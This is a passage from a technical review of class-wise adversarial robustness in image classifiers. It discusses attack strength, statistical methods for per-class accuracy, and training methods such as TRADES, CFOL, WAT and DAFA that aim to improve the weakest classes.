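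The table shows their results for networks trained with three defences: TRADES, MART and hypersphere embedding (HE). TRADES penalises the model when an attack changes its output, and HE produces networks whose confidence is unusually evenly spread.

| Defence | Attack | Overall | Cat TPR | Deer TPR | Horse TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | PGD | 56.3% | 29.4% | 40.6% | 66.9% |
| TRADES | Temperature-PGD | 54.6% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 66.0% |
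| MART | PGD | 58.2% | 35.4% | 37.7% | 67.5% |
| MART | Temperature-PGD | 54.3% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 66.1% |
| HE | PGD | 60.7% | 34.5% | 47.9% | 70.5% |
| HE | Temperature-PGD | 50.4% | 17.6% | 23.0% | 66.9% |

Under PGD, MART seems to improve accuracy on cats by six points compared with TRADES, but under Temperature-PGD the difference is only 0.1 points. Switching from PGD to Temperature-PGD also moves HE from the best overall accuracy of the three to the worst, and lowers its accuracy by 25 points on deer but only four on horses.

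For a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, switching from PGD to Temperature-PGD lowered the TPR for deer by 2.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by just 0.3 points, which would normally suggest that PGD had been strong enough. Three classes scored slightly higher under Temperature-PGD, so each attack must have succeeded on images that the other missed, and combining them would have lowered the scores further.

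Tian and colleagues' attack exposed existing weaknesses that plain PGD had understated, though they describe it as enlarging the disparity between classes. An even stronger attack could widen the gaps further, or narrow them by causing the classifier to mislabel more horses.

### A large gain under a single attack

In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) report that changing the training labels makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust, and more evenly so across classes. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network for ten epochs in two ways, both using ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03. The second also used *label augmentation*, which adds outputs for the manipulation applied to an image. The label for an altered picture of a cat puts 97% of its weight on "cat" and 3% on the manipulation.

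| Error rate | Clean images | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.87% | 94.06% |
| Adversarial training | 32.18% | 70.32% |
| Adversarial training with label augmentation | 26.70% | 32.70% |

According to the abstract, label augmentation "boosts adversarial robustness by 53.50%". This figure is the relative fall in error, from 70.32% to 32.70%. The error fell by 37.6 percentage points, so robust accuracy rose from 29.7% to 67.3%.

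The class-level result is much smaller. Amerehi and Healy measure imbalance by the standard deviation of the class error rates. Label augmentation lowered it from 17.78 to 16.76 points on clean images, which is the 5.73% improvement in the abstract, and from 15.77 to 15.33 under attack. The original model had the smallest spread under attack, 4.71 points, because it misclassified nearly every image. The standard deviation divided by mean robust accuracy fell proportionally more, from 0.53 to 0.23, but almost all of that fall comes from the higher mean. Amerehi and Healy plot the class error rates but give no number for the worst class, so the size of any gain there is unclear.

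All the figures under attack come from 40-step PGD, the only adversarial attack used in the tests. It has the same budget as the attack used in training and differs mainly in its number of steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing only with the training attack, because the model may have learned to defeat that attack in particular.

There is reason to suspect that the attack was too weak. It raised the label-augmented model's error only six points above its clean error, compared with 38 points for ordinary adversarial training. When Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2019 at about half the budget, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 27.6%. Better training might explain some of the difference, but a change to the labels would have to be remarkably effective to explain all of it.

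The extra outputs may have weakened the attack. If PGD maximises the loss over all outputs, it can raise the loss by moving confidence from "cat" to the manipulation outputs, without making "dog" or any other image class win. Amerehi and Healy do not specify whether their test attack included these outputs. An adapted attack would ignore the extra outputs and try to push one wrong image class at a time above the true one.

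The improvement on clean images does not depend on the attack. Label augmentation recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, and it also lowered the error on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. Finding out whether it made the network harder to attack, and in which classes, requires testing it with AutoAttack and an adapted attack. A quick first check would be to repeat the PGD test with larger budgets. If any class's TPR stayed well above zero at a very large budget, the attack was failing.

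## Sampling error in per-class results

In the invented example, retraining lowered the attacked TPR of class C from 40% to 20%. But the test set has only 100 items of C, and another 100 from the same source would have given somewhat different figures, even with the same two models and a perfect attack. This sampling error grows as the number of items shrinks, so a test set large enough to measure overall accuracy may be too small to measure the TPR of a single class.

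### How precise a single TPR is

If a class has $n$ test items and a true TPR of $p$, the standard error of its measured TPR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true TPR is the rate we would measure on unlimited images from the same source. In about 95% of samples, the measured TPR is within two standard errors of the true TPR. A robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, while a TPR of 50% on one class of 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. Splitting a test set into $K$ equal classes multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{K}$. For a rate of 50% on ImageNet's validation set, the standard error rises from 0.2 points for the whole set to 7.1 points for a single class.

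The usual shortcut for a 95% interval is the measured TPR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the measured TPR in place of $p$. This is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network correctly classified none of the 100 images in its worst class under attack, so the shortcut gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester knew the true TPR exactly.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For every possible true TPR, it works out the standard error from that value, and it keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured TPR $\hat{p}$. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

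$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Correct answers | Measured TPR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 (class C, original model) | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 20 of 100 (class C, retrained model) | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 400 of 1,000 (a CIFAR-10 class) | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| 20 of 50 (an ImageNet class) | 40% | 28% to 54% |
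| 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |

The last row is realistic. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, mentions ImageNet tests on 5,000 images, an average of five per class, so breaking the results down by class would be nearly useless.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The two intervals for class C do not overlap, which is good evidence that its TPR really fell. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, and comparing them ignores that both models were tested on the same 100 items. A paired comparison uses that information. Suppose the results for class C were as follows.

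| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 12 | 28 |
| Original model wrong | 8 | 52 |

The 28 lost items are the item-level regressions, and the retrained model gained eight others. McNemar's test ignores the 64 items on which the models agree. If the models were equally robust on class C, each of the other 36 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the exact two-sided p-value is

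$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

(capped at 1). For 28 losses and eight gains, it is about 0.001. Tossing a coin 36 times would give a split at least this uneven about once in 800 tries. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$, or 5.7 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 9 to 31 points.

This test requires the number of items the retrained model lost and the number it gained, which can't be determined from TPRs of 40% and 20% alone. If the model lost 20 items and gained none, p would be about 0.000002. If it lost 40 and gained 20, p would be about 0.01.

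In the pair of robust CIFAR-10 models from Angioni and colleagues' study, the newer model lost 126 of 2,000 images and gained 144, which gives a p-value of about 0.3. The newer model ranks higher, but this test doesn't show that it is more robust.

McNemar's test also can detect only large changes in accuracy when a class is small. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03, so a net loss of fewer than six images cannot be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Six images are 0.6% of a CIFAR-10 class but 12% of an ImageNet class.

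An evasion test attacks each model separately, so the two models receive different altered versions of each photograph. A pair therefore consists of two results for the same original photograph, one showing whether a new attack fooled the first model and the other whether a new attack fooled the second. Both attacks must be equally thorough, or the results may show a convincing gain that does not exist.

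The test items also have to be independent of each other. Five adversarial versions of each of 100 photographs count as 100 independent items, not 500, and so do 500 malware samples that come from 100 programs. The tester should first reduce each group to one result, for example by counting a photograph as robust only if the model classifies all five versions correctly.

Attacks with a random start could also add noise, because a second run may succeed on an image where the first failed. *RobustBench* repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models and found that overall accuracy changed very little.

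### The bootstrap for F1 and precision

Neither the Wilson interval nor McNemar's test works for F1. The Wilson interval is for a proportion of a fixed number of items, but the denominator of F1 includes the number of items the model assigns to the class, which changes from sample to sample. McNemar's test can't compare precision either, because the two models assign different items to class C, 190 for one and 55 for the other.

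The bootstrap handles both. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the source it came from and draws new test sets from it:

1. Draw items from each class at random, with replacement, until the class has its original size. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' outcomes for each item together, compute the F1 of class C for each model, and take the difference.
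3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the limits of a 95% interval.

This needs no new training and no new attacks, only the stored predictions.

In the example, a standard approximation gives roughly the intervals a bootstrap would. For the F1 of class C under attack, they are 0.22 to 0.34 for the original model and 0.17 to 0.35 for the retrained one. The change in F1 is −0.018, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.08. So we can't tell from these data whether C's F1 rose or fell, although its TPR clearly fell.

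The bootstrap fails when a model gets every item of a class wrong, which is common under attack. Every resampled test set then also has an F1 of zero for that class, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval for the TPR is the better choice in this case.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true TPR of 50% on each of ten classes, and the test set has 100 items per class. Each measured TPR then has a standard error of five points. On average, sampling error alone will put the lowest measured TPR at about 42% and the gap between the best and worst classes at about 15 points. A tester who didn't allow for this would wrongly report that the model is unfair and has a weak class.

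The effect grows with the number of classes and shrinks with the number of items in each. The following figures are for models whose true TPR is 50% on every class.

| Classes | Items per class | Expected worst-class TPR | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 47.6% | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 42.3% | 15.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 37.5% | 25.0 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 27.5% | 45.1 points |

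The bias mostly disappears if one class is much worse than the rest, because that class will then come last in nearly every sample. This can make it hard to compare two models fairly. Suppose the original model has one class at 20% and the others far above it, and a defence brings all ten classes to 30%. With 100 items per class, the worst class will measure about 20% for the original model and about 23% for the retrained one, so a true gain of ten points will appear to be about three.

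A tester can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the gain, by picking the class on which the original model did worst and checking the retrained model on it. That class came last partly through bad luck, which won't fully repeat. In the example with ten equal classes, a second model that was no better but made independent errors would score 50% on the chosen class, an apparent gain of eight points. If both models were tested on the same images, the false gain would usually be smaller, since images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

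Averaging over several of the worst classes reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack averages 5.6% over the worst ten classes with their method and 4.9% with the best competing one. The difference is seven images in 1,000, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, without accounting for how the classes were chosen. Their result on a second network, 6.7% against 4.0%, is harder to attribute to chance.

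The simplest remedy is to name the class of interest before looking at any results. If the main concern is missing a pedestrian, the tester should measure robustness on the pedestrian class, whether or not it turns out to be the worst. If no class is an obvious choice, the tester can split the test set in half, find the worst class on one half and measure it on the other. The second measurement is unbiased for that class, but it may still be too optimistic about the worst class overall, because the class that did worst on the first half may not be the true worst. Halving the data also multiplies the standard error by about 1.4, and that error is already large for an ImageNet class with 50 images.

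Splitting the test set can also show when a model's high score is due to luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes many CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Some reached more than 95% accuracy, against an average of 94.4%. But with long training, the best quarter of networks on one half of the test set were only 0.02% better than average on the other half.

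### Testing every class

If a defence has no effect and a tester checks ten classes separately at the 0.05 level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one class will appear to have changed. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the tester can expect up to 50 false alarms. The error limit that Shah and colleagues derive for the GF-Score deals with this problem by covering all classes at once.

Holm's correction does the same for p-values. The tester sorts the p-values of the $K$ classes from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/$K$, the next with 0.05/($K$ − 1), and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the tester stops and treats that class and all later ones as unproven. This keeps the chance of making any false claim to at most 5%, even if the results for different classes are related. They usually are, since a shift in the boundary between cats and dogs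 affects both classes.

Suppose ten classes have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.03 and six values above 0.05. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.0050 and 0.0056. The third is above its threshold of 0.0063, so the tester can claim a change in only two classes, although four have p-values below 0.05.

In the three-class example, the fall in C's TPR easily survives the correction. With 100 classes, the same p-value of 0.001 would fail even if it were the smallest, because the first threshold would be 0.0005. On ImageNet, the first threshold is 0.00005. To reach it, a class must lose at least 16 of its 50 images after retraining, even if it gains none. A tester who cares about five ImageNet classes should therefore name them in advance and correct for only five tests.

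### Variation between training runs

All the methods above treat the trained models as fixed, so they can show only that one retrained network is worse on class C than one original network. Each training run produces a different network, so the tester has to train several, not just add test images, to find out whether the defence harms class C in general.

Accuracy differs noticeably between training runs even without an attack. When *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500 seeds, accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. The accuracy of a single class under attack varies more. For this reason, *DAFA* (2024), which gives weak classes more weight and a larger perturbation budget in training, used three seeds and averaged the last five epochs of each. For networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.18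 points for average robust accuracy and 1.19 points for the worst class. DAFA raised the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5%, far more than variation between seeds would explain. On CIFAR-100, it raised the worst class from 1.3% (standard deviation 0.94 points) to 2.3% (0.47 points), a gain equal to one of the class's 100 test images.

Pethick and colleagues found a much larger spread. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), trains more often on the classes with the highest loss. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD.

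| Robust accuracy | Standard adversarial training | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 50.1% ± 0.1 |
| Worst class | 20.7% ± 2.5 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

If a new seed changed the result for each image independently, the standard deviation for a class of 1,000 images at 31% could be at most 1.5 points. The spread of 5.2 points suggests that many images of a class change together between runs, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Some of the spread may come from when training stops, since Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *CFA* that the robust accuracy of the worst class can differ by nearly ten points between neighbouring epochs.

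Readers can easily mistake "± 5.2" for a confidence interval. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which tests detectors trained with three or four seeds, shows how to compute one. For $m$ runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor $t$, which is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, allows for the uncertainty in $s$. The interval for worst-class accuracy is therefore 18% to 44% for CFOL and 14% to 27% for standard adversarial training. The interval for the difference, computed in a similar way, is about −1 to 21 points. Three runs per method are barely enough to establish a gain of ten points. CFOL also improved the worst class on four other datasets and with a different type of network, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

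Pooling classes gives steadier results. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports an average robust accuracy of 17.8% on the rare classes over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The group average was stable across runs, but results for individual rare classes may still vary a lot.

The widest spread is in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. At one budget, the certified share averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. They tested only 100 images per network, but sampling error would account for no more than five points.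 When they split the images in half, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, so some networks really were more robust than others. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less. Le and Cao also stopped training each network when it reached a set test accuracy, which partly explains why the networks' accuracies were almost identical.

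Results from a single seed can rank two defences in the wrong order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences for models whose weights are public, using a harmfulness score on which lower is better. In one test, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5 with the first seed. With the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times.

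To judge a defence on a class, the tester should train the original model, the control and the retrained model several times each, and compute an interval for the difference in the class's TPR across runs. If all the runs use the same test images, this interval leaves out the sampling error of the test set. A bootstrap that resamples both runs and test images can cover both sources of error, but it needs more than three runs, because resampling so few will understate the variation between runs.

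## What per-class tests show about adversarial training

Adversarial training makes every class of CIFAR-10 harder to attack, but it helps some classes much more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one of the same design, using PGD with a budget of 8. The table gives TPRs, calculated from the paper's error rates, for the two classes that the normally trained network classified least accurately on clean images and the two it classified most accurately.

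| Class | Original, clean | Retrained, clean | Cost | Original, attacked | Retrained, attacked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 0% | 17.3% | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 0% | 33.6% | 33.6 |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 0% | 65.7% | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 0% | 59.2% | 59.2 |

Cats gained the least accuracy on attacked images and lost the most on clean ones. The retrained model misclassifies about a third of clean cat images. No class could have become easier to attack at this attack budget, because the original model already got every attacked image wrong.

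### The early studies

Benz and colleagues, who found that cats are the weakest class in CIFAR-10, published their plan before they ran the experiments, which left them less freedom to select striking results afterwards. To test whether the weak classes depend on the network, they compared how each network's class accuracies deviated from its average. For normally trained networks of different designs, the similarity between these patterns was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.83 on CIFAR-100, where 1 means identical. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made even less difference.

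These CIFAR-10 comparisons used clean images, so they don't show that robust accuracy follows the same pattern. Tian and colleagues tested robust accuracy more directly, with four defences and five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cats had the lowest TPR in all 20 combinations and cars the highest. The 20 results are not independent, because the same four networks faced every attack, but the weakest class evidently does not depend on the choice of attack. Cats were also the weakest class in 13 of the 17 published models that Shah and colleagues tested in 2026.

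The weakest class can depend on how the images are damaged. Benz and colleagues found that dogs, not cats, were the weakest class under most natural corruptions, such as frost and pixelation.

Tian and colleagues also measured the gap between the best and worst classes on six datasets. It reached 40 to 50 percentage points on four of them: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs of similar subjects to CIFAR-10) and SVHN (house numbers). The gap was 6 points on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, and up to 80 points on ImageNet.

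For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Tian and colleagues plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes. The gap over all the classes must be at least as large, so their figures may understate it. But sampling error inflates the gap. If all 12 ImageNet classes had a true TPR of 50% and 50 test images each, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 23 points, so most of the 80-point gap must be real.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 46% on average and 23% on its worst class under 20 steps of PGD. In their main comparison, TRADES scored 51.7% and 25.2% under 100 steps. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so the two pairs probably come from different training runs or settings. In both, robust accuracy on the worst class was about half the average.

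### Similar classes

One explanation is that cats look like dogs. Networks tend to confuse similar classes under attack, and Tian and colleagues found this on all six of their datasets.

*DAFA* describes an experiment that tests this explanation by changing the classes trained alongside cats. The researchers adversarially trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat pictures and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. This is strong evidence that cats are not inherently hard to defend.

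In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell birds from one other class. The networks did worst on birds when the other class was deer, better when it was horses and best when it was trucks, which is also the order of those classes from nearest to farthest from birds. The order was the same with normal training, so similar neighbours make a class harder to classify with or without adversarial training.

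The paper also reports that, across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy correlates with a class's average distance from the others. The correlation is weaker evidence because the distances come from the adversarially trained network. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together, whatever caused the confusion.

### The two-Gaussian model

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves with different centres. The hard class has the wider curve. A linear classifier adds up an item's features and chooses the class based on whether the total exceeds a threshold.

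An attacker with budget ε can move every feature by ε towards the other class. Training against this attacker is therefore the same as ordinary training on two classes whose centres are each ε closer to the middle. The two classes' distributions then overlap more. The easy class has the narrower distribution, which is taller near its centre, so the classifier makes fewer errors overall if it assigns more of the overlap to that class.

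For a worked example, take a single feature. The easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the budget is 1. The best threshold $t$ is where the two curves cross:

$$\frac{(t+m)^2}{2} = \frac{(t-m)^2}{8} + \ln 2$$

Here $m$ is the distance of each centre from zero. In ordinary training $m$ is 2, which gives a threshold of −0.34. In adversarial training $m$ is 1, and the threshold moves to 0.24, closer to the hard class.

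| TPR | Original, clean | Retrained, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy class | 95.2% | 98.7% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Hard class | 87.9% | 81.1% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Average | 91.5% | 89.9% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

Average robust accuracy rises by 2.3 points, while the hard class loses ten. Before the retraining, the two classes were almost equally robust.

The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but one of its predictions fails. Xu and colleagues prove that in the model, adversarial training improves accuracy on clean inputs for the easy class, as it does here. In their own experiment, however, accuracy on clean images fell after adversarial training for cars and ships, which are easy classes. A linear classifier with one threshold can only improve on one class by getting worse on the other, while a neural network can change in more ways.

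*DAFA* also disputes the role of a class's spread. It reports no correlation between robust accuracy and within-class variance across the CIFAR-10 classes. Ten classes are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the experiments with different neighbours make similarity the better supported explanation.

### Larger training budgets

A class can also become less robust under stronger adversarial training. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) adversarially trained networks with budgets from 4 to 16, then attacked each with FGSM, the one-step attack, at a budget of 16. The table shows the TPRs for one of their network designs on CIFAR-10.

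| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Average robust accuracy rose by 12 points, but cats and deer became easier to attack. Robust accuracy for cats fell by 4.2 points, which is not much more than the variation between training runs that other studies report for the worst class. But cats did worse at every step, and accuracy for deer also fell, so chance is a less likely explanation.

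A bigger concern is that FGSM is a weak attack. Under 20 steps of PGD at the same test budget, the average was 3.3% for the smallest training budget and 23.9% for the largest. Cats may have had almost no robustness to PGD to begin with, in which case the fall in the table would not appear under that attack.

Ma and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of the class TPRs, which rose with the training budget under every attack they tried. Under PGD, the standard deviation rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points, but the standard deviation divided by the average TPR fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Under FGSM, both measures rose. The evidence for a trade-off between average robustness and equality therefore depends partly on the attack and on how one measures inequality.

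They also prove that, for a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions, the variance increases with the training budget. So in the worked example above, the threshold keeps moving towards the hard class as ε grows.

### Does the gap come from the data or the training?

Pethick and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at a range of budgets and found that some classes were already much less robust than others. They conclude that these classes are weak because of the dataset, not because of adversarial training. They also write that adversarial training makes the gap between the average and the worst class much larger. The two claims are compatible, since the data could create a gap that training then widens.

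Tests at a budget of 8 can't show how much training contributes to the gap between classes. The original model scores 0% on every class at that budget, so any robustness the retrained model gains is likely to look like a new gap. Suppose it takes a change of 0.4 to fool the original model on a typical cat and 0.8 on a typical car, and adversarial training multiplies both by 15, to 6 and 12. At a budget of 8, the attacker still fools the retrained model on most cats but no longer on most cars. The test now shows a wide gap, although training helped both classes by the same factor.

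A better comparison uses the smallest change that fools each model on a typical item of each class. If the ratio of the car value to the cat value is the same for both models, the gap comes from the data. If the ratio is larger for the adversarially trained model, adversarial training has helped cars more than cats. A tester could also attack both models at many budgets and compare their per-class accuracy where their average accuracies match, for example where each model gets half of the attacked images right.

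The gap on clean images needs a different control. Xu and colleagues use the two-Gaussian model to answer whether it widens only because adversarial training makes the model worse overall. A tester could also answer this experimentally by training a network normally, stopping when it reaches 84.5% clean accuracy to match their retrained network, and comparing the two networks on cats.

### Giving weak classes more weight

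Most methods for helping weak classes give more weight to errors on those classes in training. In a simple version, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of each class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 after every epoch and lowered the other weights by the same amount. The weakest class's robust accuracy rose by about 7 points, but the average across all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine must have lost about ten points on average.

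In normal training, giving cats a fixed weight 100 times that of any other class raised the clean TPR for cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

FRL, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, treats two kinds of error separately. Some items are wrong even without an attack, and others are right until the attacker changes them. The shares of these two kinds add up to the robust error of the class:

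| Share of the class | Cat | Car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 34.8% | 6.1% | 28.7 |
| Wrong only under attack | 47.9% | 28.2% | 19.7 |
| Robust error | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |

More than half of the gap in error rates between cats and cars under attack comes from cats that the network misclassifies even without an attack. FRL sets a tolerance for how far a class may exceed the average on each kind of error, often 5 or 7 percentage points. If a class exceeds it, FRL gives that kind of error more weight, and it can also enlarge the class's perturbation budget in training.

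FRL starts from a network that has already been adversarially trained, which can save a lot of computation. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) proposes another method of this kind and reports that two epochs of fine-tuning were enough to greatly improve the balance between classes without losing much average accuracy.

### Training for the worst class

WAT and CFOL change the training objective from the average loss, which ordinary adversarial training minimises, to the highest loss of any class. They treat training as a game in which an opponent keeps shifting weight to the classes where the network does badly.

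In WAT, Li and Liu measure the loss of each class on a separate validation set after every epoch. The weight of class $k$ is then

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(\eta \sum_i L_k^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\eta \sum_i L_j^{(i)}\right)}$$

where $L_k^{(i)}$ is the class's loss after epoch $i$, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the method reacts. With $\eta$ at 0.1, a class whose losses add up to 10 more than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. Li and Liu include the average over all classes as an extra "class", so that the network can't neglect it.

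$\eta$ controls the trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, increasing $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised worst-class accuracy from 22.6% to 30.1% and lowered average accuracy from 47.7% to 46.0%. Increasing it further to 0.5 raised worst-class accuracy by one more point and lowered the average by another two.

Pethick and colleagues' CFOL adjusts the sampling instead of the loss weights, and draws class $k$ with probability

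$$p_k = \frac{\gamma}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,q_k$$

where $q_k$ is larger for classes with a history of high losses. With ten classes and $\gamma$ at 0.5, every class gets at least 5% of the draws and none gets more than 55%. The method needs almost no extra computation, because it updates $q_k$ from losses that training computes anyway.

Under 20 steps of PGD, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In that network, accuracy on cats and deer caught up with accuracy on birds and dogs. When Pethick and colleagues trained and tested with a larger budget of 12, CFOL still raised worst-class accuracy, from 9.3% to 17.0%.

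They also tested whether adjusting the sampling during training is necessary. They trained a network once, used its class accuracies to fix the sampling rates, and trained again. The worst class did no better than with ordinary adversarial training. But they sampled the weakest class less than twice as often as the strongest in the second run, so the result is weak evidence about fixed rates in general.

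### Different budgets and similar neighbours

Wei and colleagues' method, CFA, gives each class its own perturbation budget in training. A larger budget for cats trains the network to classify a wider area around each cat picture as "cat", which pushes the decision boundary towards the neighbouring class. *DAFA* shows this effect in networks trained to distinguish birds from cats. When both classes were tested with the same budget, the one with the larger training budget did better on clean and attacked images. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every class got a larger budget, so cats gained no advantage over dogs.

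The DAFA method takes the extra weight and budget for a weak class from the classes that resemble it. It first trains normally for 70 epochs with TRADES. It then computes $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ for items of class $i$. For each pair of classes, it moves weight from the easier class $j$ to the harder class $i$, in the amount

$$\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

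where $\lambda$ is 1 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the network gives pictures of cats an average probability of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "car", and gives dogs 0.45 and cars 0.75 for their own class. Cats then gain 0.09 from dogs and only 0.015 from cars. If those were the only transfers, the weight of cats would rise from 1 to 1.105. The method multiplies both the loss on clean images and the budget by this weight, so a budget of 8 becomes 8.8.

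The weights on the loss account for most of the benefit. On their own, they raised worst-class accuracy by 6.8 points. The different budgets alone raised it by 2.3 points, and the two together raised it by 9.2.

Two methods from 2025 work differently. Jin and colleagues' method, described earlier, penalises the confusion matrix as a whole. Zhao and colleagues train a network to copy a teacher network's output probabilities, which they make sharper for hard classes than for easy ones.

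### Average and worst-class results

The table shows CIFAR-10 results. ResNet-18 is a common image network with 18 layers, WRN-34-10 is a much larger one, and A³ is an attack that adapts its starting points to the model. CSL is Li and Liu's version of Benz and colleagues' class weights, and BAT is a 2023 method that also aims to balance the classes. Only rows with the same letter are comparable.

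| Set | Source | Network | Attack | Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | BAT | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| A | *DAFA* | ResNet-18 | A³ | DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% |
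| B | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| B | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | CSL | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| B | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | FRL | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| B | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | WAT | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| C | Li and Liu | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 51.2% | 20.9% |
| C | Li and Liu | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | CSL | 43.1% | 29.4% |
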